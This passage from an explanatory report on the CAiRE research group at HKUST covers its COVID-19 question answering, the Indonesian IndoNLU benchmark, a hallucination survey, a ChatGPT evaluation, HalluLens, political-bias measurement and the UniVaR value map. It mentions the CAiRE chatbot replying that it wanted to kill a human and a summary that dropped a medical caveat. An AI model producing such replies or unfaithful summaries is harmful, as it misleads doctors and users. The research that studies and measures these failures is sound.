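Su and colleagues also tested CAiRE-COVID's question answering on 124 pairs of questions and articles. For questions in ordinary language, the system found the answer among its top three sentences more often than T5, the strongest earlier model (0.477 against 0.404 on a scale from 0 to 1). But T5 more often ranked the right sentence first (0.282 against 0.192).

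The summaries were harder to evaluate because there was no suitable COVID-19 dataset. Giving BART the question and the marked answers raised its word-overlap score against human summaries from 11.80 to 13.32 on a collection of debates. The effect was small on three sets of news documents, and the score fell slightly on one of them.

Su and colleagues published an example of a more worrying problem. In reply to a question about risk factors, the system found a passage on epilepsy and other neurological conditions. According to the passage, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that these might be a risk factor "despite the lack of evidence". BART's summary repeated the suggestion but left out the caveat. A doctor who read only the summary would have had too much confidence in the claim, and the omission would barely change a word-overlap score.

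### IndoNLU and low-resource languages

Indonesian had around 171 million internet users in 2020, so plenty of text existed, but researchers lacked well-documented, labelled datasets. Many earlier studies also hadn't released their code or test data, so their results couldn't be reproduced. *IndoNLU* (Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues, 2020) aimed to fix both problems. Only three of its eleven authors (Winata, Cahyawijaya and Fung) were at HKUST. The others worked at three Indonesian universities, the technology company Gojek and the AI company Prosa.ai.

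Wilie and colleagues collected twelve tasks, mostly from existing datasets, and set which examples were for training and which for testing. The tasks included detecting emotion in tweets, judging hotel and car reviews, finding names in news articles and answering questions about a passage. They also gathered about four billion words of Indonesian text and used them to train a language model, IndoBERT. They released the models and set up a public leaderboard, but Twitter's rules prevented them from sharing the part of IndoBERT's training text that came from Twitter.

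The largest IndoBERT averaged 88.43 out of 100 on tasks that classify sentences or sentence pairs. XLM-R, a multilingual model with about two thirds more parameters, scored 88.27. On tasks that label individual words, XLM-R was slightly ahead, 81.92 to 81.26. Wilie and colleagues suggested that training on English helped XLM-R here, because some of these datasets contained many English names and borrowed words.

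These differences are too small to show whether a language needs its own model, especially as one task had only 100 test examples. The stronger argument for IndoBERT was that a light version with 17.7 million parameters scored almost as well as a version of XLM-R with 278.7 million, which matters to a university or start-up without much computing power.

One successor to the benchmark, *IndoNLI* (2021), presented about 18,000 new sentence pairs for testing whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, a task for which IndoNLU had only 450. It used Wilie and colleagues' models as a baseline. The collaboration probably also brought people into the lab. Bryan Wilie was at Institut Teknologi Bandung in 2020, but by 2022 Liu was thanking Wilie as a member of the lab.

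Winata's thesis was on code-switching, in which speakers mix languages within a conversation or even a sentence. People rarely transcribe such speech, so there is little training data. One of Winata's solutions was a program that takes an English sentence and its Mandarin translation and produces a plausible mixture of the two. It learned where speakers tend to switch from real examples. A language model trained with its output did better than one that used mixtures based on linguists' rules. HLTC had seen mixed Cantonese and English as a local problem worth solving, but Winata's main experiments were on Mandarin with English and Spanish with English, for which datasets already existed.

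Liu studied how to transfer what a program learns in English to other languages. One method made the program rely less on word order, since patterns learned from English can mislead it in languages that order words differently. Liu tested some of the methods on Spanish and Thai with very few examples, in one case 108. This is a sensible way to simulate a shortage of data, but Spanish is not a low-resource language, and a language that is might also lack the unlabelled text and dictionaries that such methods use.

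### What general-purpose models changed

The group built a separate system for each of these tasks, usually with its own labelled data. A general-purpose language model can now chat, track a booking, answer questions about a paper and summarise it, often from written instructions alone. The scores from 2019 and 2020 are now of historical interest, and few people would design something like TRADE's slot gate today. Test data for languages such as Indonesian has stayed more useful, because models that work in English still have to be tested in other languages.

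Members of the group anticipated the change fairly early. In August 2020, Madotto wrote about "few-shot" learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its input, with no further training. Madotto released a chatbot that used this method, the Few-Shot Bot, in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Madotto later worked at Meta on agents that use a language model to operate a computer's interface for the user.

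## How did the research turn to hallucination, bias and human values after 2021?

By 2021 Fung's group could build programs that wrote fluent English, but the programs still made mistakes. The chatbot CAiRE could reply that it wanted to kill a human, and the COVID-19 tool could drop a caveat from a medical summary. Word-overlap scores such as BLEU barely reflect such mistakes. The group began to study whether a program's output is faithful to its source and which political opinions and values it expresses.

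### The later cohort

Nayeon Lee, Dan Su, Yan Xu and Andrea Madotto, all from the early cohort, took part in this work, but most of the lead authors were newer.

| Name | Worked on |
|---|---|
| Yejin Bang | Hallucination survey, ChatGPT evaluation, political bias, human values, hallucination benchmark |
| Ziwei Ji | Hallucination survey, ChatGPT evaluation, human values, hallucination benchmark |
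| Nayeon Lee | Hallucination survey, ChatGPT evaluation, political bias |
| Samuel Cahyawijaya | ChatGPT evaluation, human values |
| Bryan Wilie | ChatGPT evaluation, human values |
| Delong Chen | Political bias, human values |
| Etsuko Ishii | Hallucination survey, human values |
| Holy Lovenia | ChatGPT evaluation |

Cahyawijaya and Wilie had already worked on the Indonesian benchmark. Bang, Ji, Lee, Ishii, Cahyawijaya and Chen used student email addresses, so they were probably graduate students, though Madotto still used a student address after finishing a doctorate.

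### What counts as a hallucination

The survey came first. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed research on summaries, dialogue, question answering, translation and text written from data tables. All eleven authors gave CAiRE as their affiliation. They defined a hallucination as generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and they used two categories from earlier research:

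- **Intrinsic hallucinations** contradict the source. For example, an article says that the United States approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary gives the year as 2021.
- **Extrinsic hallucinations** add something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, an article says that trials of COVID-19 vaccines have started, and the summary adds that China has started some.

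Ji and colleagues counted the claim about China as a hallucination, even though it may well be true, because they separated faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world). This makes checking easier, since the checker needs only the source, but a faithful summary of a false article will also be false.

How much hallucination people will tolerate depends on the task. A summary of a patient's form should add nothing, but a chatbot that never went beyond what the user had told it would be dull. Small talk is awkward training data because the human replies often contain facts that appear nowhere earlier in the conversation, and a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported facts too.

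Other datasets have this fault by accident. The builders of WikiBio, a dataset for generating short biographies, paired the fact box on each Wikipedia page with the page's first sentence. In 62 per cent of cases the sentence contained information that the box lacked. But models also hallucinate when the data is clean, and Ji and colleagues listed several reasons:

- The model misreads its input or concentrates on the wrong part, and mixes up two similar people or things.
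- Many systems pick at random among the likeliest next words. This makes the text more varied and less reliable.
- In training, the model predicts each word from a correct human-written passage. In use, it continues from its own words, so one mistake can lead to more.
- A large model may favor what it memorised in training over the document in front of it.

The remedies mostly follow from the causes. Researchers can pay people to write or correct training examples, filter out badly matched pairs, or retrieve extra facts for the model. They can also have the model plan its content before writing, reward it for faithful output, or make word choice less random as a sentence goes on. Some of these methods make the text less fluent or varied. Ji and colleagues didn't test the remedies against each other, so their survey doesn't show which works best. Fung also co-wrote a 2023 paper on RHO, a remedy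 for chatbots that ties their replies to outside knowledge. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a later survey, cites RHO.

Hallucination was also hard to measure. According to one study cited by Ji and colleagues, a quarter of the summaries from the best systems of the time contained hallucinations, although the systems did well on word-overlap scores. One alternative to these scores is to generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and check whether the answers match the summary. Another is to use a model that judges whether the source implies the summary.

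The second method would probably have missed the error in the COVID-19 summary, which left out a caveat but neither contradicted its source nor added to it. The two categories therefore don't cover omissions, a kind of error that had already appeared in the group's published work.

### Testing ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Ten weeks later the group posted *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023). They tested ChatGPT on public datasets (21 in the first version of the paper, 23 in the final one) covering eight kinds of task, including summarisation and translation. They also designed a test in which ChatGPT, which could only produce text, had to make visual content by writing code.

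ChatGPT did better on most tasks than other language models that had been given no examples of the task, and it beat models trained specifically for some of them. It understood languages in non-Latin scripts better than it wrote them. Follow-up instructions from a person raised a word-overlap score for its summaries by 8 per cent and a translation score by 2 per cent.

ChatGPT was weaker at reasoning. In the final version of their evaluation, Bang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 63.41 per cent over ten categories of reasoning and called ChatGPT an unreliable reasoner. It was better at deduction (drawing a conclusion that follows from the premises) than at induction (generalising from cases). *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research and Perspective Towards the Future* (2023), a review that drew on the evaluation, also listed mathematical, temporal and spatial reasoning among ChatGPT's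 weaknesses, along with questions that require combining several facts.

These scores have wide margins of error because the samples were small. On a 30-question test, for instance, a score of 63 per cent has a margin of about 17 percentage points either way, so only a large difference between two categories would be meaningful. The average also depends on which ten categories the group chose. The model has long been superseded, so the scores don't show what current systems can do.

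The finding about hallucination has held up better. ChatGPT had no access to an external knowledge base, and it produced more extrinsic hallucinations, drawn from what it had memorised. This exposed a gap in the survey's definition, because people often ask a chatbot questions without supplying a document that the answer could contradict.

### Revising the definition

Bang and Ji worked on this gap as interns at FAIR, the Meta laboratory that Fung had joined. Their work led to *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests with a revised definition of hallucination. It is only loosely a CAiRE project, because five of the eight authors worked solely at Meta and the other three gave HKUST, not CAiRE, as their university affiliation.

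Bang and colleagues redefined "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the user's input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data. They treat factual error as a separate problem. For example, if a model's training data ends before the 2024 Olympics and it names the 2021 Games as the latest, it is out of date but hasn't hallucinated.

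| Output | 2022 survey | HalluLens |
|---|---|---|
| A summary contradicts the article | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| A summary adds a claim the article doesn't contain | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| A chatbot describes an animal that doesn't exist | No standard definition yet | Extrinsic |
| A chatbot gives an outdated answer that matches its training data | No standard definition yet | Not a hallucination |

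The second row is a bit confusing because the invented claim about Chinese vaccine trials has changed category. Bang and colleagues' two categories also overlap, since they still describe extrinsic hallucinations as ones that the input can neither support nor refute.

HalluLens has three new tests. The first uses 5,000 short questions that a language model writes from Wikipedia pages. The model writes new questions for each evaluation so that developers can't train on the answers. The second test requires longer answers. The third has questions about made-up things, such as an animal whose name combines parts of two real animals' names, and a good model should decline to describe them.

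On the short questions, GPT-4o answered nearly everything and got 45 per cent of its answers wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the test, got 27 per cent of its answers wrong but refused 57 per cent of the questions. Across all the questions, GPT-4o answered about 43 per cent falsely and 53 per cent correctly, while Llama answered about 12 per cent falsely and 32 per cent correctly. Which is better depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Llama accepted 7 per cent of the made-up things as real, and GPT-4o accepted 42 per cent. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison between them matters more than the exact percentages.

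The first test is limited because outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues marked answers against Wikipedia, which they assumed the data includes. In practice, the test is therefore close to a test of factual accuracy, and it could penalise a model for repeating another website's error.

Researchers outside CAiRE haven't settled on this definition. *HALoGEN*, a benchmark of 10,923 prompts by Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, defines a hallucination as any statement that conflicts with established world knowledge or the input. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with "training data or reality". An outdated answer is a hallucination for Ravichander and colleagues but not for Bang and colleagues. The distinction hardly matters to users, because the answer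 is wrong either way. It's more useful to developers, who can fix outdated knowledge by letting the model look things up but may need to train it to admit ignorance instead of inventing an animal.

### Political opinions in headlines

Faithfulness doesn't help with questions where people disagree about the right answer. In 2021, Bang, Lee, Ishii, Madotto and Fung studied the "political prudence" of chatbots. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Bang, Chen and colleagues examined eleven openly available models. Other researchers had often given models a questionnaire such as the Political Compass, which places people on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one. Bang and colleagues thought this hid differences between issues, so they had the models write news headlines instead.

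The method has four steps:

1. Ask a model for headlines on a topic, such as same-sex marriage, until there are 1,000.
2. Ask the same model for headlines that are openly for and openly against.
3. Turn every headline into a vector that represents its meaning. For each ordinary headline, find the most similar one in the "for" set and in the "against" set.
4. Average the similarities and compare the two sides.

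In symbols, the distance to the "for" set is

$$d_{\text{pro}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\text{sim}(\hat{y}_k,\, y_{\text{pro}}^{k})$$

where the first term in the brackets is an ordinary headline and the second is its closest match in the "for" set. The distance to the "against" set works the same way, and the strength of the stance is the absolute difference between the two. Bang and colleagues reported it as a percentage.

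Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and issue were neutral. The models leaned liberal on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare, but split evenly on reproductive rights, with five for, five against and one neutral. Larger models were not reliably more neutral. Llama 2 13B scored 23 in favour of same-sex marriage and 14 against immigration, while the smaller Llama 2 7B scored only 3.3 on same-sex marriage.

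The group also studied how the headlines framed each topic. It counted the people, places and organisations in them and checked whether the tone towards each was positive or negative. Most models wrote a lot about the United States, even on unrelated topics. Jais, an Arabic and English model, featured the United Arab Emirates in 64 per cent of the topics.

The low number of neutral results doesn't show that the models lean strongly, because with 1,000 headlines per topic, even a tiny lean can be statistically significant. A more serious problem is that the method can count accurate news as opinion. Bang and colleagues gave "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States" as an example of the larger Llama model's support for same-sex marriage, but that headline is true. A model that mostly reported events since 2015 would also appear to support it. Bang and colleagues acknowledged that two opposing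 anchors can oversimplify a debate, and that they hadn't considered how hallucination affects the results.

Their idea of neutrality, an equal distance from both sides, is also open to dispute. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from outside CAiRE, argues that political neutrality has no clear definition, so neither does political bias. On climate change, for example, it isn't obvious that headlines halfway between the two camps would be the least biased.

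*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), also from outside CAiRE, applied the Political Compass to eight models in 300 configurations. Most leaned libertarian-left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format changed the results considerably. Bang and colleagues used a single headline prompt instead of a questionnaire, so their scores could be just as sensitive to wording. Their approach still seems better for finding out what a user would read, because people ask chatbots to write text far more often than to fill in questionnaires.

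### A map of values

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to compare models' values beyond politics. They argued that standard surveys reduce values to too few dimensions, such as the six in Hofstede's theory of culture. Their system, UniVaR, learns its own representation of values from the models' answers.

The researchers began with 87 values, such as individualism versus collectivism, drawn from five bodies of research, and used language models to write questions about each. After checking the questions by hand, they kept 4,296 and paraphrased each one four times. They translated all the versions into 25 languages and put them to 15 models, then machine-translated the answers into English so that UniVaR couldn't simply recognise the language. Eight of the models supplied the training data, about a million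 pairs of questions and answers.

UniVaR treats each combination of model and language, such as ChatGPT in Chinese, as having its own set of values. In training it receives two samples of answers from the same combination and learns to give them similar vectors, while pushing samples from different combinations apart. The loss for a batch of B pairs is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(Z_1^{(i)}, Z_2^{(i)})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\text{sim}(Z_1^{(i)}, Z_2^{(j)})/\tau)}$$

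The Zs are the vectors for the two samples, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar samples from dissimilar ones. The loss is small when each sample is much closer to its own partner than to the others in the batch.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues then tested whether UniVaR could identify which of 127 combinations had produced an answer. It did so correctly 20.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent for the best ordinary text representation and 0.8 per cent for guessing. On a two-dimensional map, answers in the same language mostly clustered, even when they came from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were near each other, as were German, French and Spanish, and Indonesian, Malay and Arabic. English was some way from the other European languages.

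In one example, ChatGPT stressed freedom of choice about vaccination when it answered in English and social responsibility when it answered in Chinese. UniVaR's map should reflect this sort of difference. But UniVaR's training never labels an answer as favouring freedom or responsibility. It only rewards telling the sources of answers apart, which could also be done using habits of phrasing that survive translation.

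Cahyawijaya and colleagues checked for this by testing UniVaR on questions that have little to do with values, such as requests for computer code. Its accuracy fell sharply, which they took as evidence that it represents values. The check is useful but inconclusive, because UniVaR was trained on questions about values and might do worse on code only because code is unfamiliar. A stronger test would use essay questions in a similar style that don't involve values.

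The map also shows how far apart two sets of answers are but not which values differ, so someone still has to read the answers. It includes no human respondents, and the group compared it with a well-known map of human cultures only by eye. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), from outside CAiRE, instead starts with people who answered the World Values Survey and places models among them. This makes it possible to measure how far a model is from actual people, but it goes back to ten dimensions.

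Cahyawijaya and colleagues said that UniVaR is not a benchmark of whether a model has the right values. *CALM* (2026), by other researchers, uses UniVaR's identification test to assess a different method of representing culture. UniVaR covers only languages with plenty of digital text, so it omits most of the low-resource languages that the group had worked on.

### Ethics principles and advice on governance

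Fung also studied differences in values through policy, working with Hubert Etienne to compare Chinese and European principles for AI ethics. CAiRE features the subject on its home page under the title "Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?" Published principles show what their drafters want from AI, while UniVaR's map is based on models' answers, which may depend more on the models' training text than on any policy.

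Safety and governance were among CAiRE's founding areas, and Fung had several outside roles in them besides those at the World Economic Forum and the Partnership on AI. She lists membership of the expert network of the United Nations' advisory body on AI governance, and of a working group at the engineering association IEEE on how organisations should govern AI. She was also on the advisory board of an AI for Social Good project run by UN bodies, Google and a network of Pacific Rim universities.

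These roles gave her a way to bring the group's research to people who write rules and standards, but membership alone doesn't show that any of them adopted it. She was also a consultant in 2022 for Meta, one of the companies that such rules would affect.
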